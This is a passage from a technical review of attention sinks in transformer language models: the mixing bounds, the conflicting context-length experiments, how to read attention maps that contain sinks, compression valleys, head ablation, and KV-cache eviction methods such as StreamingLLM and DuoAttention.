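If every token sends 80% of its attention to the sink, only 20% can carry changes from other tokens. Each layer then multiplies the total by 1.2, so three layers multiply it by 1.2³, or about 1.73. The table groups the paths by the number of layers in which they pass through attention instead of the residual connection.

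| Steps through attention | No sink | 80% on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Total | 8 | 1.728 |

The path with no attention steps is the token's own residual stream, which the sink doesn't affect. Excluding this path, the sink reduces total influence from 7 to about 0.73. Influence through one attention step falls to a fifth of its original value, and influence through attention in all three layers falls to less than a hundredth. The sink therefore reduces indirect influence most, and deep models have much more of it. With 32 layers, the total including the residual path would be about 4.3 billion without a sink and about 342 with one.

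These numbers are upper limits on sensitivity. The real sensitivity may be far lower, because changes that arrive by different paths can cancel out and most layers stretch most changes by much less than C. Lowering the limit therefore does not prove that the sensitivity itself falls. The derivation also leaves out layer normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word changes the queries and keys, and therefore the weights.

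Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The bound supports the prediction about size, since the total for H heads and L layers is (H + 1)ᴸ. Its support for the prediction about text length is weaker, because the total is the same for a text of any length and a longer text only divides it among more tokens. That prediction relies more on the result, described in the previous section, that attention spreads out as texts grow.

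### Whether even attention makes tokens more alike

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) shows that spreading attention more evenly does not necessarily make tokens more similar, contrary to a central assumption of this account. If a head's value and output matrices reinforce what is distinctive about a token, averaging over other tokens weakens the distinctive part and makes the tokens more alike. But if the matrices subtract some of what is distinctive, a token that attends only to itself becomes less distinct, and averaging can preserve the differences.

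In trained models, spreading attention evenly usually makes tokens more similar. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, about half of the heads met the condition under which similarity must rise as attention becomes more even, and few met the condition under which it must fall. Replacing the real attention weights with even ones considerably raised the average cosine similarity between tokens. These measurements cover one attention step at a time and scale up each head's contribution to the size of the residual stream, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

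A head can also stop mixing without a sink by making each token attend to itself, a pattern called diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B and 6% in GPT-2 Medium put at least 40% of their weight on the diagonal, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Because both patterns stop mixing, over-mixing by itself can't explain why sinks are so much more common than diagonal attention.

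The proposed explanation is that sinks need smaller weights than diagonal attention, because every query has to match the same key rather than a different one. In the simplest case, where all token vectors are perpendicular, the weight-decay penalty grows with the square root of the number of tokens for a sink and with the number itself for diagonal attention. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore raises the penalty from 10 to 100 units for a sink and from 100 to 10,000 for diagonal attention. In single blocks trained on a copying task, the penalty for a sink barely grew beyond 100 tokens, while the penalty for diagonal attention grew almost in proportion to length. Long contexts could therefore favour sinks simply because diagonal attention incurs a much larger penalty.

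### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested their account on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about William Shakespeare, which left the number of tokens the same, and measuring how much the vectors changed throughout the model. Without the BOS token, the change affected the other tokens much more. The attention maps also became much smoother, with weight spread over many tokens.

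They also gave the model lists of numbers to add up. With BOS, the tokens' final vectors stayed further from their average than without it, and this difference grew with the length of the list. This measurement is closer to the definition of rank collapse than the one-word test is.

Both tests have the same confound. Gemma normally receives a BOS token at the start of every text, so removing it takes away the sink and also gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues' own small models, when trained with a BOS token at the start of every sequence, broke down without it. A model in that state might spread a change widely for reasons unrelated to mixing. The one-word test also used only one edit to one passage.

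Mistral 7B would be a better model to test, because without BOS it loses nearly all its first-token sinks but still predicts short texts well. If the effect of a changed word still spread further in Mistral without BOS, a general breakdown of the model could not be the cause.

### Sinks in larger models

Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about size on all three Llama 3.1 models, using texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.8.

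| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% |

The rate rises with model size, as predicted. However, depth, width and the number of heads all increase together, so three models cannot show which one matters. The no-op argument could also explain the trend, because a model with 16,128 heads can have many specialised ones that are idle on most text.

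The number of active heads per layer (those below the threshold), however, does not fall as the models get deeper. It is about 17 in the 8B model, 17 in the 70B model and 28 in the 405B model. If the purpose of sinks were to offset greater depth, this number should fall. The count is crude, since a head just below the threshold may still send most of its weight to BOS. It suggests that sinks stop mixing from growing in proportion to the number of heads, but not that they reduce mixing in each layer to make up for depth.

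### Two experiments on context length

Two groups tested how the length of training texts affects sinks, and their results conflict. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with the same number of tokens in every training step. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with text length and then levelled off, while validation losses remained comparable. They conclude that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on ever longer texts.

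Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In some runs, they varied the maximum length. In others, the model still processed the whole text, but the training loss included only predictions at late positions.

| Positions counted in the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
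| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

As long as the loss included early positions, a sixteenfold increase in maximum length hardly changed the sink rate. When the loss excluded them, the sink rate fell to between 1.2% and 13.0%. In three of the four runs that computed the loss only on late positions, perplexity was as good as in the baseline or slightly better.

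Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. They observed that sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself. In their account, the first token is a reference point, readily available at every position, that lets such a head reduce the influence of distant text.

A sink lowers the weights of near and distant tokens by the same factor, so it cannot make a head local by itself. It helps when no nearby token matches the query. Suppose 3,999 distant tokens all have a logit of 0. Without a sink, they would share all the weight, but a sink with a logit of 11.5 reduces their combined share to about 4%. A nearby token can still take most of the weight if its logit is well above 11.5. The short-range account is therefore close to the no-op argument, applied to heads whose useful information is nearby.

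### Whether both accounts can hold

Each account is hard to reconcile with the other group's results. If sinks come from predicting at early positions, models trained on 128-token texts should have many of them, since all their positions are early, but Barbero and colleagues found almost none. If sinks protect against mixing over long contexts, models trained to predict only at late positions should depend on them heavily, but Sun and colleagues measured very few.

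Differences in scale could explain the missing sinks at 128 tokens. Barbero and colleagues' models had about a sixtieth of the parameters and a twentieth of the training tokens, and both groups found that sinks grow with more training. Text length may therefore affect how soon sinks form more than whether they form. The larger experiment also used no texts shorter than 256 tokens, so both results would fit a sink rate that rises at short lengths and has levelled off by 256 tokens in a large model.

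The low sink rates in the late-position runs may partly result from how Sun and colleagues measured them. They calculated every rate on texts of 64 tokens, but these models were trained to predict only after position 1,024 or 2,048. Heads at later positions, such as 3,000, might still use a sink. Massive activations grew about tenfold in three of the four runs instead of disappearing, which hints at this, although massive activations do not guarantee a sink.

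Measuring sinks in longer texts would require some care. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* evaluated small models on texts of 96 to 768 tokens and found that the first token's share of attention fell with length, mostly because the same total was divided among more tokens. In models with 410 million parameters, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found signs that sinks are less confined to the first position in longer contexts. A fair test would look for sinks at any position, use only late queries, and compare each token's share of attention with an even split.

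If the collapse in the late-position runs is real, cancellation could explain it. After a thousand tokens, an idle head could spread its attention evenly so that the values largely cancel out, which it cannot do near the start of a text. Neither group tested this explanation. Cancellation would fit the no-op argument but count against the over-mixing account, because spreading attention evenly is the mixing that sinks are supposed to prevent.

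Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for effective long-context learning is too strong. Their experiment shows that sinks become more common in small models as training texts get longer, but it includes no model that lacked sinks and failed on long texts. Sun and colleagues' late-position models are possible counterexamples, since three of them matched the baseline's perplexity with contexts of 4,096 tokens or more. They are inconclusive, though, because they may have sinks at late positions, and average perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can find and use a particular fact far back in a text. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that sinks are an easy way for softmax attention to limit mixing, and that models trained on predictions at every position usually learn to use them.

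## Whether sinks carry information, and how to read attention maps that contain them

When an attention map shows 80% of a head's weight on BOS, BOS usually still contributes less to the head's output than all other tokens combined, because its value vector is so short. Sinks at punctuation marks and other later tokens can have long value vectors and so affect the output, and there is some evidence that later layers use what these sinks add.

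### Weight times the length of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that takes the values into account. They write a head's update to token i as

yᵢ = aᵢ₁ f(x₁) + aᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … , where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the output matrix maps it to the width of the residual stream, and b_V is a bias that many newer models omit. Token j's contribution is the length of its term in the sum, aᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

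In this invented example, the sink has the largest weight and the smallest contribution.

| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| river | 0.15 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.30 |
| bank | 0.05 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.20 |

"Bank" has a sixteenth of the weight of BOS but contributes two and a half times as much.

The measure ignores direction. If f(x) for "bank" were (−6, 0), its contribution would rise to 0.30, but its weighted vector would exactly cancel that of "river", leaving only the small vector from BOS in the head's output. A small contribution is therefore good evidence that a token hardly affects the output, but a large one doesn't prove that the token affects it much.

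Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. They found that the separator contributes little, because its transformed value vector tends to be short where its attention weight is high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's small contribution explains why changing its weight hardly affects BERT's predictions, as Clark and colleagues had found.

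The weights also didn't show that BERT gives common words shorter transformed values. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed value was 0.75, but frequency rank had almost no correlation with weight (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, matching words between the two languages was also more accurate with contributions than with weights.

### What the first token's vector contains

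A token can contribute to the output without carrying information about the text. In Llama 2, for example, the first token acts almost as a constant.

*BOS Summary* reports the same for two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The first token's vector hardly varied across inputs in either model. The paper's method changes this by removing the causal mask for the first token at one layer while the model processes the prompt. The first token can then attend to the whole image and question, and later tokens can attend to its updated vector.

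This edit made the first token's vector specific to its prompt. The researchers tried to match each first-token vector to its prompt among 500 candidates, using the average vector of each prompt's other tokens. At the best layer, they matched 68% of prompts correctly in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% by chance. The edit also made the first token a weaker sink, reducing its share of attention by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B. The default-key account predicts a weaker sink when the first token's vector changes with the prompt.

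It is less clear how much the models benefit from the added information. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 0.3 to 1.4 points above the next best method in four image-and-text models, and 3.6 and 1.4 points above it in two language models. On individual benchmarks, the gain was often smaller than the variation between runs. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, scored 61.5% ± 2.8 on MMStar, a test of image understanding, compared with 59.9% ± 2.4 for the best alternatives. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark. The experiment shows clearly that an ordinary first token lacks information about the prompt, partly because of the mask, but it is weaker evidence that later layers can make good use of such information.

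### The reference-frame account

A constant vector could still be useful as a fixed point of comparison. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that sinks act as the origin of a coordinate system, which lets a model keep its tokens' vectors in consistent positions relative to each other. They distinguish three arrangements.

| Reference frame | Example | Main sinks | Heads specialised in them |
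|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Llama 3.2 3B | BOS | 120 |
| Distributed | Qwen2.5 7B | several tokens, most often commas | 7 |
| Bidirectional | XLM-RoBERTa | first and last tokens | 77 |

Part of their evidence is the angle between the sink's value and the update that attention makes to other tokens. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine of this angle averaged 0.97. They interpret this as the sink guiding the orientation of the other vectors. But a head that gives most of its weight to one token will usually produce an output close to that token's value, so the cosine would be high whether or not later layers used the sink as a reference.

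Their explanation for the first token's special role, that its rotation angle is zero under rotary position embeddings, is also doubtful. With these embeddings, position affects an attention logit only through the distance between the two tokens, so shifting a whole text by ten positions would change the first token's rotation angle without changing any logit. Gu and colleagues also found first-token sinks in a model with no position encoding.

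The measurements come from sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, which are so short that the first token gets a large share of attention even without a sink. If a head spread its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position, the first token's average weight would be 0.41 in a six-token sentence and 0.09 in a fifty-token one. The distributed pattern in Qwen2.5 could partly result from how the researchers counted. Qwen2.5 has no BOS token by default, so a head that always attends to the first token attends to a different word in each sentence, and a count by word would miss the sink.

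Models with unnormalised sigmoid attention predict text about as well as softmax models and have almost no sinks, so a transformer doesn't need a sink to keep its representations consistent. Some models may still use sinks for this, but Ruscio and colleagues' measurements fit equally well with heads that use the sink to stay idle. In either case, engineers can use the sink as a reference point. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes MagicPIG, a method that does this with the nearly constant keys of sink tokens.

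### Compression valleys

In the middle layers of many models, the vectors of all the tokens in a text appear to collapse into very few dimensions, which researchers call a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces this to the same massive activations that usually produce the sink.

They measure compression by stacking the tokens' vectors into a matrix and computing its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which show how strongly the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

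H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

It is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and highest if they extend equally in all directions. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. It follows that p₁ is at least (c + α)/(c + 1), where c = M/R. A long enough first vector therefore forces the entropy down.

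Suppose a text has 100 tokens, where the first token's vector has length 100, the other 99 have length 1, and all are perpendicular to each other. Then c is about 101, p₁ is about 0.99, and the entropy is 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.61 for 100 equally strong directions. The matrix looks almost one-dimensional, even though the 99 ordinary tokens are as distinct as they could be.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that αR is small compared with M in the compressed layers, so the entropy valley mostly reflects the length of one vector. They interpret the middle layers as a phase in which the model keeps high-level context and discards redundant detail. The drop in entropy alone doesn't support this interpretation, because entropy would fall just as far even if the other tokens lost no information. Computing the entropy without the first token would show how much the rest of the text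 is compressed.

The link with sinks is well supported. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the entropy fell and the sink rate rose at the layers where the first token's vector became very long. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's output for the first token. The sink rate in later layers fell from its normal 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This shows that both effects depend on massive activations in the finished model. A model trained to form sinks without massive activations, as some of Shangwen Sun and colleagues' models were, might have no valley.

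Not every transformer has a compression valley. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found one in an ordinary baseline but no clear valley in models with gated attention, which also had much weaker sinks.

In a given model, the valley begins at the same layer for every prompt, but the amount of middle-layer attention to BOS varies between prompts. The pattern of attention to a sink can therefore contain information about the text even if the sink's own vector does not.

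### Sinks that mark a group of tokens

Sinks at later tokens may have a different function from the one at the start. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, and release". A later token catches the tokens that follow it by becoming a sink for their attention, and tags them when its value adds the same direction to all their vectors. In the release step, the residual stream carries the tag to deeper layers, where other heads can use it to treat the tagged tokens as a group.

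They show how this can work in a two-layer attention model that averages only the numbers after a separator. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1), and the separator enters as (0, −s), where s is large. The second entry stores the tag. For the sequence "1, 3, separator, 2, 4", with s = 100, the model works as follows.

| Token | Initial vector | After layer 1 | Logit for the last token's query in layer 2 |
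|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 9,801 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 9,801 |

In layer 1, the logit is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. The last token's logit is 100 for the separator and at most 17 for any number, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The separator's value is (0, 100), which the residual connection adds to the token's own vector. The numbers before the separator cannot attend to it and receive only (0, 1). In layer 2, the logit is the product of the two tags. The last token therefore divides its attention equally between 2 and 4, and the output is 3, the correct average.

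The separator is a sink, since it attracts attention whatever numbers follow it. Its value vector has a large norm, so this attention isn't a no-op, and the model needs it to solve the task. The separator has no meaning of its own, but attending to it records which side of the boundary a number is on.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem proves only that one particular choice of weights works, although they say that averaging requires this mechanism. The final version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, makes the weaker claim that the mechanism can solve such a problem and emerges when a model is trained to do so.

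Evidence from language models is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in one attention head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. When they plotted the head's outputs along their main directions of variation, the tokens formed two clusters according to which sink they attended to. Similar clusters appeared in layer 17. This fits the release step, but tokens that share a sink also tend to come from the same part of the text, which could also explain the clusters.

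To test whether the mechanism helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with three methods. OATS approximates each weight matrix as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one, while Wanda and SparseGPT only set weights to zero. In the heads shown, OATS preserved the sinks, and Wanda and SparseGPT lost some of them. Without examples in the prompt, the three compressed models scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The OATS model outscored the other two by more as the number of examples rose to five, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve with examples at all. Tags that separate one example from the next would explain this, but the compressed models also differ in many other weights. Deleting only the tag direction from an uncompressed model would be a more direct test.

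The final version adds probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes detected information in the tags, such as whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that later layers use that information.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, which covers 11 model families, also finds that some later sinks differ from first-token sinks. They arise mainly in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and attract less attention than BOS. These secondary sinks also differ from the full stops and line breaks that acquire massive activations at the same layer as the first token and then behave like it. A sink's position in the text is therefore not enough to determine its role.

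*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used sink strength to predict hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the input. A classifier given only features of the attention maps outperformed earlier attention-based detectors. Most of the signal came from a few heads and layers. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, even though it had no access to those vectors. This suggests that some sinks aren't inert, but the paper notes that the correlation doesn't show that sinks cause hallucinations.

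Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias and no-op accounts apply to the first-token sink, while catch, tag and release applies to sinks that depend on the prompt. The evidence supports both parts of this division but is stronger for the first-token sink, because interventions in several models show that the first token acts as a constant. The evidence that later sinks carry information comes from clusters, probes and correlations.

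### What removing heads can show

If a sink head is idle, removing it should not hurt the model's performance. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head in 12 ways, based on its attention weights, values or output. They then zeroed the output of heads whose score passed a threshold and measured accuracy on MMLU.

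On average, more than 12% of heads could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. The best score for identifying inactive heads was usually the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, which ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. A score based only on attention to the first token missed more than 7% of inactive heads on average. One reason is that a head can spread its attention over several tokens with short value vectors and produce almost no output.

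The share of removable heads is far below typical sink rates. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, about 94% of heads have a first-token sink at the 0.3 threshold. Many sink heads must therefore produce output that the model needs, at least at some positions. This is possible because a head that puts a third of its attention on BOS still has two-thirds for other tokens.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove separately for each input, so a head removed for one question could remain active for the next. The 12% figure therefore doesn't mean that engineers could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. The Llama 2 head that responds to code, for example, would look useless in a test on Wikipedia alone.

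Average scores can hide the effect of removing a rarely active head, even when the test text includes cases where the head matters. Suppose a head is active at one token in a thousand, and removing it raises the loss at that token by 2, which makes the correct prediction about seven times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.002, and perplexity by 0.2%. Removing a head can show that the model doesn't need its output for a particular set of predictions, but not that the head was doing nothing, because another head may be compensating for its absence.

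### Attributing behaviour to heads with sinks

Researchers sometimes leave the BOS column out of attention maps and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This makes the other tokens easier to compare, but hides whether the head is active. If BOS has 80% of the weight and two words have 15% and 5%, rescaling gives the words 75% and 25%. The result is the same if BOS has 99% and the words have 0.75% and 0.25%, although their combined weight is then only a twentieth as large. Keeping the sink in the map and showing the contributions alongside the weights is better. Comparing the length of the head's whole output with that of other heads in the layer then shows whether its attention pattern is worth interpreting.

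A large contribution from the first token may be the same in every text, so it needs a further check. Averaging the head's output over many texts and subtracting that average leaves the part that depends on the current text. For the same reason, replacing a head's output with its average is often a better test than setting it to zero, which also removes any constant that later layers depend on. The resulting damage can make the head seem to process information when it only supplied a bias.

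Sinks later in the text need a different test. If a comma or line break has a large value vector, researchers can remove that vector's direction from the representations of the tokens that attended to it, then check whether attention in deeper layers or the model's predictions change. If either changes, the sink is part of the computation, and researchers shouldn't dismiss the head as idle just because it attends to punctuation.

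The input should also match the model's training. In a model such as Mistral 7B, an attention map made without BOS may lack sinks that appear in normal use. The texts should include the kind that might activate the head. Measuring the loss token by token makes it easier to find the few positions where the head matters.

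## What happens when the sink is dropped from the cache

Removing the sink that keeps a head idle can ruin a model's output, even though removing the idle head itself often does little harm. Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to shorten the KV cache.

### Why engineers trim the cache

In Llama 3 8B, each of the 32 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each of these vectors has 128 entries of two bytes, so one token takes up

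32 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

A text of about a million tokens (1,048,576) needs 137 GB of memory, more than an 80 GB GPU has. Generation slows down as the text grows, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Many models also fail on texts longer than those they trained on, which for Llama 2 were at most 4,096 tokens.

Window attention seems to solve all three problems by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, say 1,024, and dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. For Llama 3 8B, a cache of that size takes up 134 MB however long the text becomes. But the first entry dropped is the first token's, and in most models that token is the sink. The loss of quality may therefore not be small and gradual, even though most of what a model needs to predict the next word is nearby.

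### How eviction changes the weights

Dropping a token from the cache removes its term from the softmax denominator. If the sink had weight a₁, the weight of every other token j changes from aⱼ to

aⱼ / (1 − a₁)

If a sink has 80% of a head's attention weight, the other tokens have 20%. When the sink is dropped, their weights must sum to 100%, so each is multiplied by five. The table shows the effect on the head's output if the sink's value vector is zero and the weighted average of the other values has length 1.

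| Weight on the sink | Factor for all other weights | Output length before | Output length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Output grows most in the heads that were most idle. A head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a full-sized update built from tokens that matched its query poorly. Nearly all heads in a model such as Llama 2 7B have a first-token sink, so they change at once, and each layer passes its errors to the next. The model also loses the nearly constant vector that the sink added to the attention output.

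The oldest token left in the cache does not become the new sink. The model computed its key and value when it was an ordinary token in the middle of a text, so it lacks the default key that a first token gets.

### Keeping the first few tokens

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) reports that perplexity jumps as soon as the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, compared with 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones.

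Replacing the four initial tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so the recovery hardly depended on the words at the start of the book. The line breaks more likely worked because of their position than because they were line breaks. In some models, line breaks can act as sinks wherever they appear, but in Llama 2 13B only the first token acquires massive activations.

The next table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books as the number of initial tokens in the cache varies. The total cache size is 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the other models.

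| Initial tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping one or two initial tokens is not enough and that keeping four generally is. They attribute this to training data without a consistent first token. Llama 2's developers put a BOS token before each paragraph and then cut the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token, and the model learned to spread its sink over several positions. Xiao and colleagues support this explanation with a small model they trained with a dedicated sink token, which needed only that token.

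However, only Llama 2 7B in this table needs more than one token. The other three recover fully with one, although the explanation should apply to them too if their training chunks also began with arbitrary tokens. Llama 2 7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, and a cache with four initial tokens is more likely to include that second sink than a cache with one. This could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it on these runs.

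The damage from eviction also varies widely between models. Falcon and Pythia get clearly worse without their first tokens but still predict text, while Llama 2 7B becomes useless.

### The StreamingLLM algorithm

Xiao and colleagues turned this finding into a method called StreamingLLM, which works on finished models without further training. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
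2. It adds the newest token to a rolling cache of recent tokens and, once that cache is full, drops the oldest one.
3. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache, not in the original text.
4. It computes attention over the two parts of the cache together.

Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens the positions 0 to 7. Without the renumbering, the distance between the newest token and the sink would keep growing and soon exceed the longest distance used in training. In models with rotary embeddings, StreamingLLM caches each key unrotated and rotates it for its current position at every step.

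Renumbering may matter less in newer models. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared renumbered and original positions in a similar method and found no significant difference. They use the original positions so the software can reuse keys it has already rotated.

### Four million tokens and a 22-fold speed-up

StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable over four million tokens of concatenated books in Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues also fed chat models a continuous stream of multiple-choice science questions. On the easier set, Llama 2 70B answered 91.37% correctly with StreamingLLM, 0.12% with plain window attention and 91.29% when it received each question separately.

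The reported speed-up of up to 22.2 times per token is relative to a sliding window with recomputation, not to ordinary attention with a full cache. That baseline rebuilds the keys and values of the whole window for every new token. The oldest token in the window can then attend only to itself, so it becomes a new sink, which is probably why the baseline predicts text well. But it is very slow because, with a window of 1,024 tokens, each head computes 524,800 query-key scores per new token, compared with 1,024 in StreamingLLM. The measured speed-up is much smaller than this ratio because a GPU computes many scores in parallel and attention is only part of the work. Plain window attention would be about as fast as StreamingLLM, but its output is unusable.

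### What the model forgets

With StreamingLLM, a model can no longer attend to a token once it leaves the rolling cache, so the method does not give the model a longer memory. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a stream of short lines and regular questions about earlier ones, using a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to contexts of 32,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy by the distance between a question and its answer.

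| Distance in tokens | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80% | 84.60% | 77.65% |
| 1,840 | 75.30% | 77.15% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 | 0.00% | 61.60% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 46.90% |
| 13,800 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.50% |
| 18,400 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy falls to zero once the answer is outside the cache. In theory, information can travel up to W × L tokens in a model with L layers and a window of W tokens, because each layer can pass it from one token to another within the window. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate the practical reach at about 1.5 windows, but even that seems too high for exact recall, since accuracy in this test was already zero at 1.12 windows.

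This loss has little effect on perplexity. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity was 9.32 with a cache of 1,024 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096, so the model predicted the next word slightly better with the smallest cache than with one four times as large. Stable perplexity over four million tokens therefore shows that the model keeps writing fluently, but it is almost no evidence of what the model remembers.

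### Heads that need only sinks and recent tokens

Trimming the cache in every head makes the model lose access to distant text, although many heads never use it. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang et al., 2024) divides heads into streaming heads, which need only the sink and recent tokens, and retrieval heads, which need the whole text.

They identify retrieval heads by the effect of trimming on the model's output, not by their attention maps. Each set of cached keys and values gets a gate α between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of the head's output:

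output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (sink and recent tokens only)

Training adjusts only the gates, so that the model can still recall ten random passkeys from a long text. A penalty pushes every gate towards zero during this training. Heads whose gates stay high are treated as retrieval heads and keep a full cache.

With full caches for 25% of its heads, a Llama 2 model found a sentence hidden in a long text as well as it did with ordinary attention. A Llama 3 model, in which groups of heads share keys and values, needed 50%. The method cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 in models without such sharing and 1.67 in models with it. These savings are much smaller than StreamingLLM's, and the cache still grows with the text, but the model can look up distant facts. The follow-up paper *ZigzagAttention* (2025) notes that both types of head often occur in the same layer and proposes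 keeping them in separate layers.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SWAA* that keeping the sink restores little accuracy by itself when every head has a short window. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking questions about chat histories averaging 24,000 tokens. It scored 73.0% with full attention and 3.2% with a 2,000-token window. Keeping the first ten tokens raised the score to 16.0%. The score reached 38.2% when the model also used full attention while writing its answer, and 65.0% when every second layer used full attention throughout.

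### Keeping the prompt in reasoning models

Reasoning models often receive a short question and then write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, so the start of the text contains both the sink and the question. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of trimming the cache during this process, with and without a rule that keeps the whole prompt. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 500 mathematics problems. With a full cache, the model scores 93.9%.

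| Tokens kept | Without the rule | With the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% |
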